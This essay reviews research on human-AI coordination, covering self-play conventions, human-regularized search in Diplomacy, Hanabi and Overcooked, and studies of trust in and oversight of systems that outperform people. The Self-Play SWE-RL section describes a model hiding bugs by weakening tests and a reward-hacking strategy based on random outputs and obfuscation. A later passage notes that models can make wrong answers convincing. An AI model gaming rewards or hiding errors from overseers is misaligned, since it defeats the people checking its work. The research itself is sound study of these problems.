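*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to compare competing with a person and cooperating with one. In each, an AI goes left or right and then a person does. In the competitive game, the AI expects the person to choose whatever is worst for the AI. It goes right, expecting 3 points, and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the players share a score. The AI goes left because the best reply there is worth 8, but the person chooses the other reply and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

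Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two people meet on a narrow path and can pass only if both step to their right or both step to their left. Two copies of a system that learn together will settle on one side, and both sides earn the same reward. If everyone in the area steps right, about half of the systems trained this way will bump into every person they meet, even though they always pass their own copies. If there were ten equally good conventions and people used only one, about nine systems in ten would fail.

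Carroll and colleagues mention a case from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Some agents that trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play. Their copies understood this, but no person would have immediately.

Driving depends on conventions too. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a crossroads with a stop sign on every road, where a self-driving car has to follow the local custom about who goes next rather than a solution of its own. Some natural-looking driving, such as braking early and keeping a safe distance, could arise without human examples in a system that loses reward for crashing. But learning to avoid crashes with copies of itself would not teach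 the system which side of the road to use in a particular country.

### A formula for staying near human behaviour

A developer can let a system seek reward but charge it for departing from what people do. Let h(a) be the probability that a person would take action a, and v(a) the value the system expects from that action. The system looks for the policy π with the highest average value after subtracting λ times the KL divergence of π from h. The solution is:

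π(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(v(a)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The number λ sets how strongly departures from human behaviour are penalised. The formula has the same form as the one for language models trained with a KL penalty, with human behaviour as the reference.

Suppose three moves are worth 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, and people play them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, respectively, so they rarely play the best one.

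| Policy | Usual move (0.5) | Second move (0.6) | Rare move (1.0) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.51 |
| λ = 1 | 88.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% | 0.52 |
| λ = 0.1 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 56.5% | 0.79 |
| λ = 0.02 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost always | 1.00 |

At λ = 0.1, the system still plays the usual move about a third of the time, although it has found a better one. If it always played the rare move, its KL divergence from people would be ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. Multiplying by λ gives a penalty of 0.46, which would reduce the value from 1.0 to 0.54. The mixed policy has a lower value, 0.79, but its penalty is only 0.19, so it scores higher overall, at 0.60.

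The rare move becomes more likely than the usual one when its advantage in value exceeds λ × ln(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5λ. Its advantage here is 0.5, so this happens when λ is below about 0.11.

Adding human data also brings back some imitation bias, and λ controls how much. Because the formula multiplies by h(a), an action that people never take gets a probability of zero, however good it is. New ideas such as AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences would start at a disadvantage, and common human mistakes with an advantage. Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on the harm in two-player zero-sum games. If both players use such policies, neither could gain more than a fixed multiple of λ by switching to another strategy.

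### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy without talking is a good test because it mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly, so allies who can't talk have to guess each other's plans. In a drawn game, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally strong players would each average one-seventh, or 14.3%.

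Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. They first tested it on a two-player version, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players and won all 13 games as Austria. With an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck, the score was 78%. (A program trained specifically to exploit DORA still beat it about 90% of the time, so DORA shared KataGo's weakness as well as its strength.)

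In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The human-started program learned by much the same method as DORA but started from networks trained on human games. During its training games, it kept choosing from moves that the original human-trained network suggested.

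| Single program | Six copies of | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |

One DORA playing with six SearchBots did slightly worse than average, while one SearchBot playing with six DORAs did far worse. Neither program is simply stronger, since each did worse than average when outnumbered by the other. DORA also did badly among copies of a second DORA that the researchers had trained in the same way from different random settings. Human error can't explain this, because no people or human data were involved. The two versions had apparently learned different conventions.

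Human data raised the score among SearchBots from 11.0% to 36.3%. It did not help among DORAs, so the gain depends on partners and opponents that play somewhat like people.

### Searching while staying near human play

Jacob and colleagues tested the effect of λ on programs that had already learned from people. For chess and Go, they used a search like AlphaGo Zero's, which gives a bonus to moves that a network considers probable. When the network has learned to imitate people, a larger bonus keeps the search closer to human play. (The search penalises a slightly different KL divergence, with the two policies in the opposite order.)

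Their chess networks, called Maia, had each learned from about 10 million online games between players of similar ratings. The Go network had learned from about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each network's first choice matched the human move.

| Network | No search | Search with a moderate bonus | Search with the smallest bonus tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
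| Chess, players rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With a well-chosen bonus, search made the networks stronger and slightly better at predicting people. The networks with search won more than 85% of games against the same networks without it. Prediction probably improved because people look ahead too. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for the stronger players, who presumably plan more deeply, but by only 0.2 points for the 1100-rated players at their best setting, which used a larger bonus than the one in the table.

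These results show that a search can improve on imitation while staying human-like. The comparison was with imitation alone, so the results aren't evidence that human data would make a program like AlphaZero better at chess.

In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on what the other six players do at the same time, so the program has to work out all the players' policies together. It lists up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. Then it repeatedly samples one set per player, calculates how well the alternatives would have done, and updates every policy using a version of the formula above.

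With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, which pulls it only slightly towards human play, it beat search without a human penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. But the opponents were six copies of the imitation policy, so knowing how people play was especially useful in this test.

### Diplodocus against people

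*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added a penalty for departing from human play to self-play training. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, surprised experienced players with its odd strategies as Germany and England.

Diplodocus assumes that players vary in how closely they follow typical human play, which is set by λ. When it plans a turn, it gives the players values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but it chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001. At that setting, an order a million times rarer than the usual one becomes equally likely if its value is only 0.0001 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.0014, higher. If value means the expected share of the score, this is about a seventh of a percentage point.

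Human data therefore barely restricts the orders Diplodocus gives after the first turn. It mainly affects what the program expects other players to do and how it evaluates positions. This helps explain why the program plays so strangely even though it relies heavily on human games. On the first turn, it uses a λ of 0.01, which makes its openings more like human openings.

The researchers trained two versions, keeping Diplodocus-High closer to human play than Diplodocus-Low. They tested both in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The researchers paid people by the hour, regardless of results, to discourage collusion.

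The table adds results from games in which the researchers drew the players at random from a set of programs. BRBot trained against imitations of people but could choose its own moves freely.

| Program | How it used human data | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Not at all | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | As a starting point | 15% | Not tested |
| DNVI-NPU | As a starting point and for suggesting moves during training games | 20% | Not tested |
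| BRBot | To imitate the other players | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | In every search, with a weaker pull in training | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | In every search, with a stronger pull in training | 28% | 27% |

Training on human games only at the start helped very little, because later self-play drew the program away from human conventions. Using human data throughout training helped much more. All these programs had the same network architecture, so architecture can't explain the differences. However, the random draw favoured programs that had learned to play with people, because most of the programs in it used networks trained on human games.

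In the tournament, Diplodocus-High had the highest Elo rating and DORA came 32nd among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. The standard errors were about four percentage points for Diplodocus and three for DORA, so the 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is unlikely to be due to chance. Diplodocus-High's lead over BRBot and the best people could be, however, and Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the results don't show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

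### Human-like, predictable or easy to work with?

The researchers also asked three Diplomacy experts to study games by DORA, BRBot and both versions of Diplodocus. Each expert saw seven games from each program, without knowing which program was which.

One expert thought Diplodocus-High was the most human-like program, "a boring human, but a human nonetheless", yet least wanted to work with it. They preferred Diplodocus-Low as an ally, partly because they found it easy to predict what would make it change sides, but added that an opponent might exploit this predictability.

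Another expert chose Diplodocus-High as the strongest, the most human-like and the best ally, and called Diplodocus-Low very weak. The third chose Diplodocus-Low in all three categories, although it sometimes made strong moves that the expert would not have expected from a person. Three people who each saw different games can't settle which version is better. All of them preferred some version of Diplodocus to DORA, and one expert criticised DORA for picking fights and failing to cooperate with its neighbours.

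The experts judged the programs' strength and style, but nobody tested whether the experts could explain the programs' decisions or predict their moves in new positions. By the automatic measure, a program is more human-like if it matches human moves more often, but a player can know that a move is common among people without knowing the reason for it.

### Cooking with a self-taught partner

Carroll and colleagues studied pure cooperation in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. They share a score, so each gains by helping the other. Some of the five kitchens had narrow passages where the cooks could block each other, and others required them to divide the work.

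They trained some agents by self-play and others with a varying population of AI partners. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of the games to train a simple model that imitated human players. A third kind of agent began with self-play and gradually switched to playing with this model. It still learned by reinforcement, so it did not have to copy the human players.

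The self-play agents did very well with their own copies but much worse with a separate imitation of people, which the researchers had trained on the other half of the games. Then 60 people each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent that had trained with the human imitation did better than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. A person playing with this agent sometimes scored more than two people playing together.

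Watching the games helped the researchers see why. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and sometimes stood waiting for a person to serve soup from it while the person filled the other one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually played as if everyone would move in one direction for a particular task, and kept colliding with a person going the other way until the person gave up. When carrying onions, the human-trained agent chose its direction to suit the person.

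Self-play agents can be quite predictable, however. In another kitchen, they always carried soup by the same route, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to move aside. This may be why human data helped less with real people than with the imitation, which could not adapt. When predictability comes from rigid habits, as it did here, the person may have to do all the adjusting.

The imitation behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so training with it may have helped by preparing the agent for a wider range of situations, rather than because the data came from humans. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained with a population of AI partners had the same problems, but they did not rule it out.

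A later experiment suggests that variety in training can partly replace human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi to handle many conventions and tested it and three other agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi did better than the average score with an expert human partner, though the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.045).

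Training with many efficient partners doesn't prepare an agent for a person who wants something else. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person preferred to make tomato soup, but an agent trained with a pool of self-play partners ignored this and ruined the soup by adding onions. The paper concludes that the pool should also include partners with preferences that earn less reward. Developers could invent such preferences, but they would need to know something about people to choose realistic ones.

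### Tuning a Hanabi player

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory made separate versions of one Hanabi agent for playing with itself, imitating a person and working with a human-like partner. Kantack, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*, describe a simple design. The agent considers 12 factors that people had suggested, such as whether an action plays a useful card. It multiplies the expected change in each factor by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total:

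value = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₁₂w₁₂

Here h₁ to h₁₂ are the expected changes and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights. Suppose the agent has made no mistakes so far and holds a card with a 60% chance of being playable. The human-like version uses a weight of 1 for playing a playable card and −1 for playing an unplayable one, so it values playing this card at 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. The self-play version uses 11 and −1, so it values the same action at 6.2. Discarding a card known to be useless is worth at least 0.25 to the human-like version and at most 0.8 to the self-play version. If no other factors mattered, the human-like version would discard the useless card and the self-play version would play the uncertain one.

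The team chose the self-play weights by trying many combinations and keeping those that scored well when copies of the agent played together. They chose the human-like weights to match 376 decisions by one of the authors. The human-like version made the same choice as the author 64.2% of the time, but when playing with copies of itself, it scored significantly lower than the self-play version did with its own copies.

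The third version learned weights that worked well with the human-like version. It strongly avoided giving hints that singled out an unplayable card, with a weight of −5, versus 0 in the human-like version and +4 in the self-play version. This is probably because the human-like version tended to play any card that a hint singled out. A good partner for people therefore has to account for their habits, but it doesn't have to play the way they do.

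This version scored higher on average with the human-like agent than any other partner did, which is what it had trained for. With real people, it averaged the same as the self-play version, but only two very experienced players took part, so there is little evidence on whether the tuning helps people. Jacob and colleagues also found that, in Hanabi, search kept close to human play could score much higher than pure imitation while predicting human moves at least about as well.

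The work also shows why a human-like agent may still be hard to explain. The team first set the weights to describe how people said they played, but had to change them a lot to predict what a person actually did. Kantack and colleagues conclude that telling players the agent's exact weights would not help much, since players don't know their own weights. They instead propose telling players how to change their play, for example by valuing a certain kind of discard more.

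They tested this advice on another version of the agent. After 40 rounds of corrections, its choices matched 68% of the author's recorded decisions. But some weights settled at different values from the originals, because different sets of weights can produce nearly the same decisions. Even when there are only 12 numbers to explain, correctly predicting someone's choices doesn't reveal their reasons. The test also doesn't show that people could learn from the advice.

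### Will self-play preserve human language?

Human language is a much larger set of conventions. A language model learns English in pre-training, but long self-play might still make it drift away from it.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers this risk for agents that write software. In its method, one language model plays two roles. As the bug-writer, it chooses some of an existing program's tests, adds a bug that makes some of them fail, and weakens or removes tests to hide the bug. As the repairer, it tries to fix the program so that the original tests pass, and its reward depends only on those tests. Like the task-writer in *Absolute Zero*, the bug-writer gets the most reward when the repairer succeeds only occasionally.

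This training needed no human descriptions of bugs, although people had written the programs and their tests, and the model had already learned from human text. It raised the share of problems solved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two standard tests. In this technical task, training on the model's own bugs also gave better results throughout the experiment than training on bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

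Wei and colleagues argue that extensive self-play would not preserve or improve a model's use of human language, because many languages can be good enough for a particular task and a specialised one can be more efficient than English. They cite experiments in which agents communicated well in codes unlike human language, and others in which people stopped using standard language as they adapted to a machine. They also compare self-play to closed teams of software engineers whose acronyms outsiders can't understand.

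Their own experiment did not test this argument. After training, the model was better at fixing bugs that people had described in ordinary language, even though it had not seen such descriptions during self-play, so it had evidently not lost its ability to read them. However, training was fairly short, at 150 steps, and the researchers did not measure whether people could still understand what the model wrote.

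They also expect unlimited self-play to stop teaching useful skills. The bug-writer does best when the repairer succeeds around 20% of the time. It could reach that rate by adding code that randomly gives the right output one time in five, and obscuring the whole program so well that the repairer can't find and remove the added code. The bug-writer would then earn close to its maximum reward while the repairer learned nothing. Unlike a zero-sum game such as Go, this game doesn't become more useful as both sides approach perfect play.

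Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing the tasks on a large and varied collection of real programs and keeping the bug-writer close to its original instructions. They would use self-play to improve technical skills, but would try to improve a model's language only while continuing to train it on current human language. DeepSeek similarly used rewritten examples to make R1's reasoning readable. If the argument about language is right, a single round of human examples at the start might not be enough, just as starting from human games did little for DNVI.

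## How do people trust systems that outperform them and that they cannot follow?

When Go professionals adopted AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, they acted on its judgement whether or not they could explain it. Acting on a system's judgement differs from trusting it, and researchers measure the two separately. Stated trust is what people report when asked whether they trust a system, while reliance is how far they follow its advice. Calibrated reliance means following advice that is right and rejecting advice that is wrong.

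Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Someone who always follows it also gets 80 right. A second person, who overrides it only in the 20 cases where it is wrong, gets all 100. A third person also overrides it 20 times but chooses those times at random, so on average they reject 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones and get 68. The second and third people rely on the program equally often, but only the second is calibrated, and both might say they trust it.

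### Hanabi with a learned partner

The experiment closest to this question used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked 29 adults to play with two AI partners. One was SmartBot, which follows rules a programmer wrote, and the other was Other-Play, which learned by reinforcement learning with a method meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

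Each person played three games with each partner without knowing which was which, and half the group played with them in the opposite order. Participants rated the partner on seven-point scales after every game and compared the two directly at the end.

The choice of partner made no significant difference to the score (p = 0.709), although a study of 29 people could easily miss a modest difference. But in the final comparison, players significantly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred it, trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better and thought it more reliable. They also considered it the better player, with a better grasp of the game. They had no clear favourite on the eighth question, which was about mental effort.

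Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far higher with Other-Play. The table shows the three players who scored 24 out of 25 in a game with Other-Play, and the player with the highest total across all six games. The maximum for three games is 75.

| Player | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Partner preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | SmartBot, by the widest margin on the scale |
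| 19 | 68 | 48 | SmartBot, by the widest margin on the scale |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | SmartBot, by the widest margin on the scale |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | SmartBot, one step below the widest margin |

These players may have been reasonable, since the cards differed from game to game and a player could attribute a few high scores to lucky deals. Across the whole group, ratings of how well the team was playing rose with the score, but only weakly (a correlation of about 0.28). Ratings of how well the partner was playing had no significant correlation with the score.

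Players seem to have been bothered that Other-Play ignored their hints. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some became so frustrated that they stopped trying to coordinate with it, which also made the games less tiring. In Hanabi, relying on a partner means acting on its hints and expecting it to act on yours. The researchers asked about trust but did not measure this kind of reliance separately.

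The 19 players who rated themselves as experienced judged Other-Play much more harshly than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot similarly. After individual games, the novices rated the two partners about equally. MIT's summary, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, says people "consistently hated" playing with Other-Play, which is too strong for the novices. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts normally recognise familiar situations and know what to do, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge less useful.

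Players rated how well they felt they understood their partner's intentions, but nobody tested whether they could predict its moves. The two partners differed in their conventions as well as their source of knowledge. SmartBot uses common human conventions, while Other-Play has some strange ones of its own, so a learned partner with more natural conventions might have done better.

### Which partners people like

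*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, tested this with more people and more partners. Each of 241 people played Hanabi with two of eight agents, again without knowing which. After four games with an agent, players answered questions about teamwork, trust, predictability and understanding, and the researchers combined the answers into a rating from 0 to 35. Players earned more money for higher game scores, so they had a reason to value a partner that helped them score.

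Even so, the team's score only weakly predicted the rating. The correlation was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 without RandomBot, an agent that picks legal moves at random. At 0.20, differences in score account for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

The researchers also looked for predictors they could measure by having the agents play only with each other. Without RandomBot, the best predictor was how closely partners' actions were coordinated, with a correlation of 0.33, followed by the variety of an agent's actions, at 0.30. These figures come from only seven agents, which differed in many ways at once.

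Obvious blunders seem to have hurt the ratings. Players could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the presses that came after an agent played a card, the agent had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent's rating drops nine points for each percentage point increase in how often it throws away a card known to be playable. But apart from RandomBot, no agent made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time when playing with other agents, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

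Some of the best-liked partners were Off-Belief agents, which were also trained with reinforcement learning. The simplest version acts only on what the game reveals, without assuming that a hint has a hidden meaning. Each more advanced version assumes that its partner plays like the version before it. People can like a partner that did not learn by copying people, perhaps because its hints mean what they appear to mean. None of the eight agents had learned by imitation, so the study doesn't show whether people would have liked such an agent more.

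Participants in the larger study rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly. The researchers present this as consistent with their earlier study, but participants in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. The results may differ because most participants in the larger study never played with both agents and so could not compare them directly. If the larger group also included fewer experienced players, that would help explain the difference too, since novices in the earlier study had little preference.

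### Losing confidence after a mistake

People often have to decide whether to accept a system's forecast and later find out whether it was right. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of such decisions, with 2,367 participants in total.

In the first study, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and used real application data to forecast how well past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third saw both kinds of forecast, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

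In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model made more accurate forecasts than people did. Yet participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, and their explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

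This reduced people's expected earnings, because the model was still the better choice. But participants had to pick one source for all ten forecasts, so the studies show how people choose a forecaster but not whether they could have told which of the model's forecasts were wrong.

The participants also saw the correct answers, which a person watching a superhuman Go program does not. Such a person may mistake a good move for a blunder, as commentators did when AlphaGo was protecting a small but safe lead. People could therefore stop trusting a system they cannot follow because they mistook its good decisions for errors, or keep trusting it because they did not notice its real errors.

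Giving people some control over an algorithm may reduce their aversion to it. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. However, their changes could also make the forecasts worse.

### Preferring an algorithm's advice

People do not seem to distrust algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured reliance by how far people moved towards advice:

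weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that a person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They then received advice that the answer was 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had calculated this figure from earlier participants' estimates, and the others read that it was the average of those estimates. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it came from the algorithm, and 30% when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's.

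The true answer was 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to adopt the advice completely, but the participants couldn't know this. The word "algorithm" made them rely more on good advice, and might have done the same for bad advice.

This result is compatible with algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had not seen either forecaster perform chose the model more often than the person. People may start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply after seeing them make errors.

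The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and this made them less accurate. The experienced Hanabi players also judged the learned partner more harshly, although there is no sign that this lowered their scores.

Knowing that a system performs better can also lead people to prefer it. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data from a study of medical care and found that patients clearly preferred an AI provider when they knew it had a better record than the human one. They preferred the human only when the two had equally good records, although the original study had concluded that patients always prefer a human. Reading a summary of a system's record may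 therefore affect people differently from watching it make individual mistakes, even if both show that the system is better.

### Does seeing inside a model help?

If people misjudge a system because they can't follow it, showing them how it works should help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

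The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. For example, it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first experiment, the researchers showed some people these amounts and others only the prediction. They also varied whether the model used two features or eight, but chose the apartments so that both versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of them. Any difference in behaviour must therefore have come almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

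For each apartment, people first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, so they understood it better in a practical sense. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its workings. For ordinary apartments, following a model more closely would have helped, because people using the model were less accurate on average than the model alone.

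The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added the full amount for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see this amount corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula's workings also estimated the selling price less accurately.

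A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people read a note saying that certain apartments were unusual, and the harm from seeing the workings almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra detail had probably distracted people from the strange combination of rooms.

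People's stated trust in a model also did not always match their reliance on it. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model with its workings were more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model without its workings were in that model's predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow their model any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

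These results concern interpretability because participants saw exactly how the model calculated its predictions. The formula used at most eight features, and most explanations of a neural network would have to leave out far more. A note about unusual cases might be more useful, but somebody has to identify those cases first. KataGo, for example, could not have produced a warning about the rings of stones that it wrongly evaluated as safe.

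### When the system is better than the person

Many developers leave the final decision to a person so that someone can catch the system's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments to see how well this works. They used Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups' results in standard deviations.

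People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The loss was larger, at 0.54, when the AI was better than the person. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern, with the same interface and equally accurate AI in both.

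| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A review is either fake or genuine, so when a person overrides the AI, one of them must be right. To lose four points, people must have rejected four more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones in every 100 reviews. For example, they might have overridden the AI 20 times and been right 8 times. With birds, people knew more and evidently made better use of the AI's suggestions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

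This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a system that outperforms them. They add something only if they can recognise the system's mistakes, and that may take much of the skill they lack. However, the pattern is an average, and individual results varied widely. Comparing the combination with the better of two measured scores also puts it at a slight disadvantage, because chance can inflate the higher score.

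The type of task mattered as well. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but gained 0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image. The gain was not significantly different from zero.

Newer AI has not removed the loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that the agents could have missed studies or misread results.

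The two reviews differ on explanations. The earlier one found no significant difference between AI that explained its suggestions and AI that didn't. The newer one found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), but the researchers treat this as exploratory because experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

Even if explanations do cause larger gains, people may not have become better at judging when to rely on the AI. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person 60%. An explanation that persuades the person to accept every answer would raise their accuracy from 60% to 80%, but they would also accept all of the AI's mistakes. To tell justified from unjustified reliance, researchers have to measure separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. This matters because a model can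 learn to make wrong answers more convincing, as OpenAI's small pilot study suggested.

Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than asking a person to approve every answer. In the newer review, combinations in which people and AI did different parts of a task compared more favourably with the stronger of the two working alone (p = 0.031). The earlier review had found only three experiments in which the division of labour was fixed in advance, too few to draw a conclusion.

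### Does it matter how the system learned?

None of these experiments tested whether knowing that a system learned without human data changes how much people trust it. The Hanabi players did not know which partner was which. In the weight-guessing experiment, both groups read that the advice came from earlier participants' estimates, so even the "algorithm" was presented as relying on human data. Siu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a later experiment could vary what players know about their partners.

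A newer Hanabi study also leaves this question open, because human habits could have influenced both of its AI agents. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The rule-based agent's designers derived it from human play, and the learned agent trained by playing with the rule-based one.

A Go experiment could test whether knowing how a program learned changes players' trust in its advice, without deceiving anyone. Researchers could take one program that learned from human games and another that learned by self-play, and choose positions where both recommend the same move. They could truthfully tell some players that the recommendation came from the first program and others that it came from the second. If some of the shared recommendations were mistakes, the researchers could measure whether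 the description changed players' stated trust, how often they followed the advice, and how often they were right to do so.

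## When is trust in such a system justified?

The experiments on trust show how people behave when a system outperforms them, but not when relying on it is justified. Someone who cannot follow a system's reasoning can look at its past results, check each answer, examine its internals, or ask a weaker system or person to review its work. These methods support different conclusions and fail in different circumstances.

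### A clean record

Suppose a system has completed n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. AlphaGo Master won 60 games in a row against top professionals, so if those games were independent, its chance of losing the next one was probably below 3/60, or 5%. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

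The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. The rules of Go determine who won, but few other tasks have such a clear result. If reviewers notice only half of a system's failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. A system that people cannot understand may therefore seem to fail less often than it does.

The record also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. An agent that learned continuously from experience, as Silver and Sutton propose, would change after every update, so its current version would never have a long record. If the updates were small, older trials would still provide some evidence about the current version, but the formula cannot measure how much.

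The bound describes an average over situations like those in the trials, so it is nearly useless against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses. Suppose a program always loses from a position that arises once in 100,000 ordinary games. A test of 1,000 games has a 1% chance of including that position, so the program would probably pass, and the bound of 0.3% would be correct for ordinary games. But an opponent who knew how to set up the position could win almost every time, much as the cyclic attack beat KataGo.

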